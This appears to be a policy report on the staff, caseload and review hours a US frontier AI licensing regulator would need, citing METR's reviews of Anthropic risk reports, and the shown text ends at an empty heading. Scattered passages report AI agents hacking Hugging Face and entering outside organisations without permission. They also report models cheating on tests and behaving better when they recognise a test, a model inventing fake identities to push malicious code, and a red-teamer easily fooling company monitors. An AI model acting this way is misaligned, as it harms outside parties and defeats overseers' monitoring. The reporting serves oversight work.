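# How many staff and how much money would a frontier AI licensing regulator need?

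## What would a frontier AI licensing regulator do, and what decides its size?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Laws and bills usually identify these models by the computation used to train them, the developer's revenue or the model's performance in tests. Under a licensing regime, a developer would need a regulator's approval before training, using or releasing such a model. US law already requires this kind of approval for new medicines and new types of aircraft. For frontier AI, licensing is still mostly a proposal, and its supporters have said much more about the regulator's powers than about its staffing.

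The developer would usually argue for approval in a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million, and the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, a report from outsiders who attacked the system to find its weaknesses, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its abilities. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, an operator already needs an approved safety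 case before it gets a licence.

A covered developer is a company that falls under the licensing rules. A case is a submission that the regulator must decide on, whether for a new model, a major change to an existing one or a licence renewal.

### The main proposals

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme that borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. Before a large training run, the developer would apply for authorisation with a timeline, a forecast of the model's capabilities and a set of security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, the regulator would check the results, and a successful applicant would receive a document setting out how it may deploy the model.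 The chapter on resources gives no headcount or budget for the new agency. The closest it comes is a comparison with the FAA's certification service, which employs over 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors and other experts.

The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent agency run by a panel of commissioners and possibly funded by industry fees. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Cloud providers and data centres would need one to run more than 10^17 operations a second. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third, though close copies of approved applications would be approved automatically. The data-centre threshold is low. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about a hundred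 would reach it, or some $3 million of hardware at the price Salvador quotes. A regulator with this remit would probably deal with far more data centres and application builders than frontier developers. ControlAI gives no staff or budget figures for its proposal.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced AI development, and create a new cabinet-level agency. After the pause, companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary gives no staff or budget figure either. The omission matters more than usual because the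 pause would end once the agency is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Without a number for "fully staffed", nobody can estimate how long the pause would last.

No country appears to run a licensing regime of this kind today. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the US Congress had done little to rein in the industry. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. China comes closest, having required companies since 2023 to register many public generative AI services and complete a security assessment before launch. However, the assessment deals largely with content and does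 not rest on a safety case about catastrophic harm.

### The regulator's work, in order

With no official figure to start from, any estimate has to begin with what the staff would do all day.

The regulator's staff would first decide who must apply for a license. If they use a computation threshold, it will need constant upkeep. Chips get cheaper, so each year more firms can afford a training run above any fixed threshold. Algorithms also improve, so a model below the threshold can come to match an older one above it. Salvador cites a forecast by the analyst Paul Scharre in which the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator's caseload grows if it leaves the threshold alone, but dangerous models may escape review if it raises the threshold to limit the work. It needs staff to keep making that choice and to deal with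 companies that dispute it.

The regulator's next task is to write guidance that tells developers what level of risk is acceptable and which kinds of argument it will consider. How much guidance it writes affects how much review work it has later. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules, such as a list of mandatory tests. Rules take more work to write and keep current, but an official can check compliance fairly quickly. Safety cases may take less work to set up, but each one needs its own review, which relies on the reviewer's judgement. Rules can become very extensive in practice. In aviation, for example, the FAA's requirements for transport aircraft include thousands of detailed conditions.

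To review a safety case, officials must check whether its claims, if true, show that the system is safe enough, and whether the evidence supports each claim. They also have to examine the assumptions about who will use the model and how. Officials have to do this more than once. In nuclear licensing, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts, and a good safety case changes throughout the life of the system. Reviews will probably get harder, too. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to rest on the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm, which evaluators roughly know how to test. Once a model is strong enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and the methods for showing this are much less settled. An estimate of hours per case based on the early cases could therefore be far too low for later ones.

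Reviewers need to do more than read the evidence, because the developer has produced most of it. Buhl and colleagues want them to verify a selection, for instance by repeating some of the capability tests. The computing for this may not cost much. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that evaluators only run a finished model, which is cheaper than training one. Khan expects the money to go on scarce specialists, whom industry also wants, and on secure computing for classified work.

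The regulator then approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. The deadline for this decision strongly affects how many staff it needs. The 1938 US drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. A regulator with a short deadline has to employ enough people for its busiest months, since developers may well submit their models at around the same time. With a longer deadline, it can employ fewer people and let a queue form, but developers will wait longer for a decision.

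After approving a licence, the regulator also has to carry out continuing supervision, which means overseeing the firm between applications through inspections, information requests or staff on site. A new way round a model's safeguards, or an upgrade that makes it markedly more capable, can undermine a safety case that was sound at approval. Officials also have to look for developers who deploy models without applying. Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment among the main challenges for the scheme, including use inside the company, which is hard to see from outside. Investigation and litigation require different staff from safety review. Covered developers can afford to challenge a refusal and could lose a great deal of money from one, and a regulator that cannot defend its refusals in court will soon hesitate to issue them. The Sanders and Casar bill would add prison terms of up to 20 years,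 which would require evidence fit for a criminal trial.

For the review part of this work, Buhl and colleagues say the regulator needs expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, the capacity to examine cases in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. They also call for secure storage for sensitive documents and some check on the reviewers, such as an appeals process or regular audits. The need for capacity most directly increases headcount, while the need for expertise increases pay, since they think the regulator may have to offer higher salaries than government usually does. Legislation can grant information powers and model access at little cost, but without them a reviewer could spend many hours trying to reconstruct what the developer already knows.

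### Testing institutes and regulators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, already do part of this job by testing frontier models, but neither can license one. Such institutes can run evaluations, study assurance methods and publish advice. Only a regulator makes binding decisions about who is covered, approves or refuses applications, attaches conditions to licences, compels firms to hand over information, punishes breaches and defends its actions in court. A testing institute's budget therefore leaves out most of the legal and enforcement staff, and much of the supervision, that a regulator would need.

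A proposal from OpenAI in June 2026 sits between the two. It would require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If an evaluation missed its deadline because CAISI lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would constrain developers least when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

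The effect of understaffing depends on the default. A shortage of evaluators would let models reach the public before the government has finished testing them under OpenAI's plan, but would delay their release under a strict licence. Those delays would bring the regulator complaints from developers and the politicians they lobby. This pressure is a decent reason to expect a licensing body to need more staff than an adviser testing the same number of models, even without its additional duties.

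The change from one to the other can be gradual. Buhl and colleagues suggest that provisional bodies could begin by giving feedback on safety cases and take on the power to decide later, since reviewers learn the work by doing it. Such a body would cost less at first, so its early budget would be a poor guide to its eventual one.

### Three ways to estimate the size

One way to estimate staffing is to multiply the expected number of cases per year by the reviewer-hours each takes, then divide by the productive hours of one employee. A reviewer-hour is one hour of a qualified official's work on a case. It differs from calendar time because a review can stay open for six months but need only a few weeks of work. Productive hours are the hours left in a year for casework after leave, training and administration. The result is a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), each the work of one person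 employed full time for a year. Multiplying it by the all-in cost of an employee, which covers salary, benefits, premises and support, gives a budget. This method makes every assumption visible, so a sceptic can replace any of them. But no licensing regulator has yet reviewed a frontier AI safety case, so the reviewer-hours are partly a guess, and doubling them doubles the estimate. The estimate also leaves out investigations and lawsuits unless the analyst adds them separately.

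Another approach is to list the regulator's tasks and price what each needs, such as lawyers, evaluators, a secure computing facility and a group of inspectors. Unlike a count of cases, this includes the staff a regulator needs even in a year when nobody applies. But the length of the list and the size of each team depend on the judgement of whoever draws it up. Khan also notes that CAISI's proposed functions are not large in budget terms but all need the same scarce experts. The same difficulty applies here, so a plan can look affordable line by line and still be impossible to staff.

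The last approach is to take what an existing regulator spends per application or per firm and apply that to frontier AI. Real budgets include costs that outsiders forget, such as appeals, training and failed computer projects. They also reflect the industry being regulated. Drug reviewers can draw on about a century of data about how medicines harm people. Nothing similar exists for frontier AI, so a review could take longer than one for a drug application of the same length. Salvador argues that an AI regulator would need nothing like the FDA's budget, because the FDA oversees so many products. These points can both be true, because the first concerns the effort per case and the second the number of cases. The analyst still has to choose which regulator to copy and whether to count its applications or its firms, and that choice can change the estimate more than any detail of the arithmetic.

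## How many developers, models and safety cases would it face?

The number of cases a year depends first on where the law sets its threshold. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set different thresholds. Neither law requires a licence, but their thresholds show how much a licensing law might cover.

Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the California total includes computation from later retraining. SB 53's heavier duties also apply only if the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. This exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale yet, which the drafters of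 a licensing law would probably want to cover.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, lists 33 models above the EU threshold up to mid-2025. They come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed 10^26 operations, so raising the threshold tenfold would cut the count from 33 to about 2. Lowering the threshold would greatly increase the count. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models start at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above that level.

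All of these counts are estimates, because many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers could publish the figures right away. Epoch AI infers many of them from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when its researchers tried it on models with known figures. The researchers also found 22 models that they thought were below 10^25 but that might have been above it. The true count for mid-2025 could therefore be from about 33 to 55. A regulator could demand exact figures, but anyone planning its budget beforehand would have to rely on estimates.

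Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but there appears to be no public count of these notifications. The figure being cited, "more than 30", is the number of AI companies the Commission wrote to in August 2026 with its first information requests under the Act. The Commission confirmed the figure on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

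The figure of 30 probably includes companies that would never need a frontier licence and may leave out some that would. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the 30-odd companies received questions about copyright because they had not published a form on their training data or had not answered informal requests. She said that questions about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission skipped others with which it was already in close contact. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

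### The forecast to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. It starts with the total computation used for AI worldwide, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a forecast based on chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from the history of training runs. The lower estimate gets three times the weight of the higher one. The paper then assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research.

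Kumar and Manning next set the size of the largest training run, which they assume takes between 5% and 50% of all training computation in a year. This share limits how many developers can train at that scale, to two if it is 50% and 20 if it is 5%. They then divide the training computation among size bands, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest one took roughly 90%. They fill each band with models until its computation runs out, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times with different inputs to get a range.

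| Models covered | Total by end of 2026 | Total by end of 2028 | New in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 operations | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) | about 48 |
| Over 10^26 operations | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) | about 34 |
| Over 10^27 operations | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) | about 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | n/a | n/a | 15 (7 to 35) |

The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. For the fixed thresholds, the last column is the difference between their 2027 and 2028 medians. This column matters most for staffing because new models bring new applications. With a fixed threshold of 10^25, the median forecast implies 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

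A threshold that moves with the frontier stops this growth. If the law covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Narrowing the band to a factor of about three gives 6 to 8, and widening it to about thirty gives 20 to 24. A steady caseload would make the regulator much easier to staff. But older levels of capability would drop out of review whether or not they had become any safer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon would need no licence in 2028 if it were 20 times smaller than the largest model that year. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of computation or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

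The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fall within the method's ranges, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from the same years. Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 is a better test, and it falls about halfway between the median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

There seems to be no full public count of 2026 releases to check the forecast against, only evidence on its inputs. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both rates are below Kumar and Manning's figure of 4.1, but that figure also includes a rising share of chips going to AI work, so the comparison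 is loose.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and between 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. Its forecast started from investment in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 is close to this, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts use the same database. The database covers only publicly known models that meet certain tests of importance, so both forecasts probably undercount, especially well below the frontier.

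### From models to cases

A regulator could face more safety cases than a forecast of models suggests. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That training taught the model to reason at length before answering, and a safety regulator might well want a separate case for it. A single model can also generate several kinds of paperwork. The European Commission asks developers to submit notifications, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, safety frameworks and reports on individual models. Officials have to read all of these, although none is a licence application.

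OpenAI's releases show how much the number of cases depends on what counts as a case. From July 2024 to June 2025, the latest twelve months that Epoch AI's list covers well, OpenAI released five models on the list: o1, Sora, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3.

- **A case for each large new training run:** three. OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on top of an existing model, so they drop out.
- **A case for each new model:** five.
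- **A case for each new model and each major update:** about ten. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, its main chatbot model at the time, in the model's first year. One of them made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.
- **Separate approval for using each new model inside the company before release:** about fifteen.

One company could therefore file three to fifteen cases in a year. A law modelled on *Certified Safe* would also require authorisation before training, which would add about three more.

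Exempting updates from approval could save work, but it would risk letting some of the most capable models in the world reach the public without a safety case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026. Judging by their version numbers, both it and OpenAI's rival GPT-6.2 Astra are updates within a generation.

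There is also a good argument for covering internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its own had gained access to three outside organisations without permission, according to The Star. The EU Act's main duties apply to models on the market, and Huxiu notes that it is debatable whether they cover a model still in testing. A licence required only for release would have the same gap. But a regulator that covered internal use would also have to review models that never go on sale, and no public database counts those.

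The regulator's workload would be heaviest in its first year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2026, more than twice the number of new ones expected that year. Unless the law exempts models already in use, the regulator could start with a backlog of more than two years' worth of applications. Some developers would withdraw old models rather than apply, which would reduce the backlog.

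### Licensing companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating frontier AI at the level of the company. The rules could, for example, cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

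They object to computation thresholds mainly because training is no longer the only source of capability. OpenAI's o1 gives better answers when it uses more computation after training, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding but probably took well under 10^26 operations to train. They also expect disputes over what counts as training, such as whether to include computation used to generate training data or on a failed run. Some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not tied to any one model.

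A company threshold makes the number of licence holders small and fairly predictable. Its effect on the number of safety cases depends on what each company has to submit, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on that. If each company submits one case a year on how it trains, tests and guards its models, ten companies would submit ten cases a year, however many models they release, though each case would be larger than one for a single model. If every model still needs approval, a company threshold could increase the caseload, because a covered company's small models would need approval as well as its large ones.

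They also expect a spending threshold to need less frequent updating, but recent spending makes that doubtful. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this pays for serving customers and would not count as research, but a threshold of $1 billion a year would have been high for Anthropic in 2023, and a company a small fraction of Anthropic's size can now reach it. A legislature would have to index the threshold or accept that it would cover a growing number of firms.

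### What could enlarge the field

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of using AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Some of the same improvements also make training cheaper. Cheaper chips add cases even if the regulator keeps its compute threshold fixed, but better algorithms add them only if it lowers the threshold in response.

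Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could add far more safety cases. These models may now be capable enough to matter. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The original developer could submit one case for such a model, but a company that retrains it or connects it to new tools might need another. Kumar and Manning leave modified models out of their forecast, so they warn that the true number under regulation could be higher. If even a few dozen companies that modify models had to apply, they would outnumber the original developers.

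Foreign developers are a smaller addition, at least near the frontier. Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are based outside the United States, and they made seven of the 33 models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which limits how many foreign firms can train the largest models. A US regulator would presumably cover those that offer models to Americans. The EU sent its information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A regulator can therefore act across borders without a global agreement, though it would be harder to enforce a refusal against a foreign company that has already published its weights.

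### Low, middle and high caseloads

These estimates are for a US regulator in its first few years, after it has dealt with any opening backlog.

| Estimate | Developers | Cases a year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10 | The law covers companies. Each submits one yearly case and one for a major change. |
| Middle | 10 | 30 | The threshold moves with the frontier and covers 15 new models a year. Each needs approval at release and for one major update. |
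| High | 30 | 150 | The threshold stays at 10^25 and covers about 48 new models a year by 2028. Each needs approval for internal use, for release and for one major update. |

The ratios of two and three cases per model come from the OpenAI example, which covers one company in one year. The 30 developers in the high estimate are a guess. Epoch AI's list had 12 developers in mid-2025. The number of models above the threshold should grow about fivefold by the end of 2028, but much of that growth will probably come from developers already on the list.

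The middle estimate seems the most realistic for planning. A legislature that started with a fixed threshold would come under pressure to raise it as the queue grew, and one that started by regulating companies would probably still want to review their most important new models. The caseload could still exceed the high estimate. At the top of Kumar and Manning's range, about 105 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028. At three safety cases per model, that would be more than 300 cases, not counting those for modified open-weight models.

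## How many hours does it take to review one safety case?

No regulator appears to have published how many hours its reviewers spent on a frontier AI safety case. An estimate therefore has to draw on evaluators who have done parts of the job and on older industries that already use safety cases. Most accounts of this work give dates rather than hours.

The documents closest to safety cases are Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports and described its process.

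### From submission to decision

A review would start with a completeness check. A case officer, with some help from a lawyer, confirms that the submission covers the right model and uses and includes the promised evidence. The officer also has to find the limits of the argument. The example case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for some further training. If the model changes more than that, the developer has to write a new case. If the limits are vague, the regulator and the developer will argue about whether the licence still applies.

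Specialists who build or study AI models then need to read the argument, because the hard part is noticing what is missing. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four general claims about the model and examined eight routes by which it might help to cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each claim clearly, whether the reasoning held up, and whether they agreed with it. They found that the arguments about three of the eight routes relied on the same tests for harmful goals. They doubted that those tests were sensitive enough, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Because one weakness can affect several chapters, reviewers can't simply take a chapter each.

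Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, almost all of it new material, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). At ten minutes a page, five specialists would need a combined 155 hours or so just to read it once.

Checking the evidence takes different skills. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, and the company wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR obtained the questionnaire for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Five employees had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned in correspondence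 that one of the five never directly answered the question. Checking that one sentence about the survey took someone who knew about survey design, and a full safety case contains hundreds of sentences. Other parts would need statisticians, security engineers or biologists.

The reviewers also repeat some of the developer's tests or run new ones. AI engineers do most of this work, and specialists handle the biology and cybersecurity tests. The tests run automatically, but people have to check the runs because models sometimes cheat. While measuring how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, so a reviewer who looked only at the scores would have overrated both models. METR had not checked the two models in identical ways.

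Reviewers also question the developer while they do this work. METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points in the sabotage report, and some took several exchanges. At four hours a point, that would be roughly 100 hours for the lead reviewer and whichever specialist raised the matter. Good answers can save work elsewhere. METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power, and reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its scan of those tasks. METR also learned from that exchange that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks.

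Senior colleagues who did not work on the case then check the reasoning, and they may also have to deal with conflicts of interest. During METR's later work at Anthropic, one team member had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A regulator would probably face such conflicts often, since developers recruit from the same small pool of people.

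Finally, the lead reviewer and a lawyer write the decision. METR's review of the sabotage report is 23 pages long, but nobody can appeal against it. A regulator would have to explain why it accepted or rejected each main claim, and justify any conditions, well enough that the decision could hold up in court.

### What METR's work took

Only one METR project has a clear figure for staff time. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for 11 weeks comes to about 1,100 hours. The work also produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the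 August report.

The 1,100 hours went into a detailed review of one kind of risk at one company. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. More hours might not have narrowed that range much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. A regulator could spend thousands of hours on a case and still be uncertain when it has to decide.

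METR's other projects were smaller. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) carried METR's account of an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and looked mostly at one week of the agents' behaviour.

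| Work | People | Calendar time | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | about 2.5 full time | 11 weeks | about 1,100 |
| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | about 240 |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face hack | 3 | 6 days on site | up to 144, plus writing up |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | a "small team" | 3 weeks | perhaps 120 to 360 |
| Review of one section of the February 2026 risk report | a "small team" | 7 weeks | unknown |

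The hours in the table assume 40-hour weeks and eight-hour days. METR does not give the team size for the sabotage report, so the lower figure assumes two people working half time and the upper figure three people working full time. Calendar time is a poor guide to hours worked. The review in the last row covered a single section and reused answers from the sabotage review, yet it stayed open more than twice as long.

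Some reviews are much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". A regulator could review many cases this way, but it would mostly be checking whether the developer's argument is internally consistent.

### Why a regulator would need longer than METR

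METR's job was easier because it reviewed Opus 4.6 after release. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In the later review of one section, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, and accepted the conclusion only because of outside evidence, including months of public use. Without that evidence, the team would probably have asked for much more information. A licensing regulator decides before release, so it would have to get that information from the developer or produce it by testing.

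The reviewers also drew on tests that METR had run for other purposes, and the three weeks do not include that work. METR said it lacked the expertise to look deeply into cybersecurity or into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not review the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A regulator would need to review those sections too, and would need different people to do it.

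The broadest exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight, and confidential information from the companies. One researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, which reading Anthropic's documents would not have revealed. METR does not report the total hours, but a regulator that wanted this kind of assurance would need far more than a desk review.

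Since October 2026, Anthropic has gone further and given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They would work at most about 9,000 hours a year at this one developer, and only if all six worked there full time. This arrangement is closer to continuing supervision than to reviewing a single safety case, but staff who already know the company's systems would need less time for each new application.

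UK AISI and CAISI test models before release, but they do not appear to publish how much staff time this takes. Supervising the tests can be substantial work in its own right. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented fake identities during one UK AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute then had to investigate whether the model had caused any real harm.

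Proposals for private audits don't settle the number of hours either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, with deep access to company information and checks that continue as risks change. The level chosen greatly affects how many staff are needed. If a legislature requires "a review" without saying how sure the reviewers must be, the work could range from reading for a week to investigating for a year.

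### Offshore platforms and chemical plants

Offshore oil and gas operators and major chemical sites have submitted safety cases or similar reports to regulators for decades, so their regulators should know what a review costs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) charges operators for the hours its specialists spend on assessment. Dividing the charge for a case by the hourly rate gives the number of hours spent reviewing it, provided the bill does not combine assessment with site inspections.

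Data from Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, are harder to use because the facility levies that mainly fund its safety work pay for inspections and investigations as well as assessments. To get hours per case, an analyst would have to multiply the number of specialists by their productive hours and by the share of time they spend on assessments, then divide by the number of cases decided. The share of time matters most. If specialists spend a third of their time on assessments, counting all of it would overstate the hours per case threefold. Without that share, NOPSEMA's income and headcount can't give a useful estimate for AI.

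Australia's 2009 offshore safety regulations gave the regulator, NOPSEMA, 90 days to decide on a new facility's safety case and 30 days to decide on a revised one. These limits measure calendar time, not hours of work, but they suggest the government expected a revision to take much less effort than a first case.

Even a perfect figure from offshore oil would show only what regulators spend, not whether it is enough. Buhl and colleagues note that little empirical evidence exists on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases are so hard to review properly that approving one can create false confidence.

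### New arguments and reused ones

Offshore platforms change slowly, and British operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. Anthropic has produced risk reports for summer 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, so its reviewers get a new one roughly every six months. The reviewers also have no settled standard to check these reports against. In the sabotage review, METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. An AI reviewer first has to work out what the limit should be and persuade the developer to accept it, whereas an engineer reviewing a pressure vessel can look up the permitted limit.

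Later cases from the same developer should take less time, because the reviewers already know the argument. Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report on 3 March 2026, and METR had updated its review by the next day, mostly by deleting two significant objections and six minor ones that no longer applied. Familiarity also helps reviewers notice omissions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an earlier version of the same argument, and METR noticed that the next report no longer listed the key assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale.

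But reuse has limits. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR disagreed, because the changes in scale and training were plausibly large enough that the old model's good behaviour was little evidence of how the new one would behave. Almost all of the August report was also new, so it seems safer to assume that an AI update takes half the effort of a first case, rather than the third that the Australian deadlines might suggest.

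AI could also do some of the reviewing. METR used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Semafor reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack, said they relied heavily on AI to work out what had happened. This probably saved them weeks. But it would be awkward for a regulator to use a developer's model to analyse evidence against that developer. METR advises companies to use several different models for important checks and have people verify the results. A regulator would need to do at least as much, which would reduce the time saved.

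### Low, middle and high hours per case

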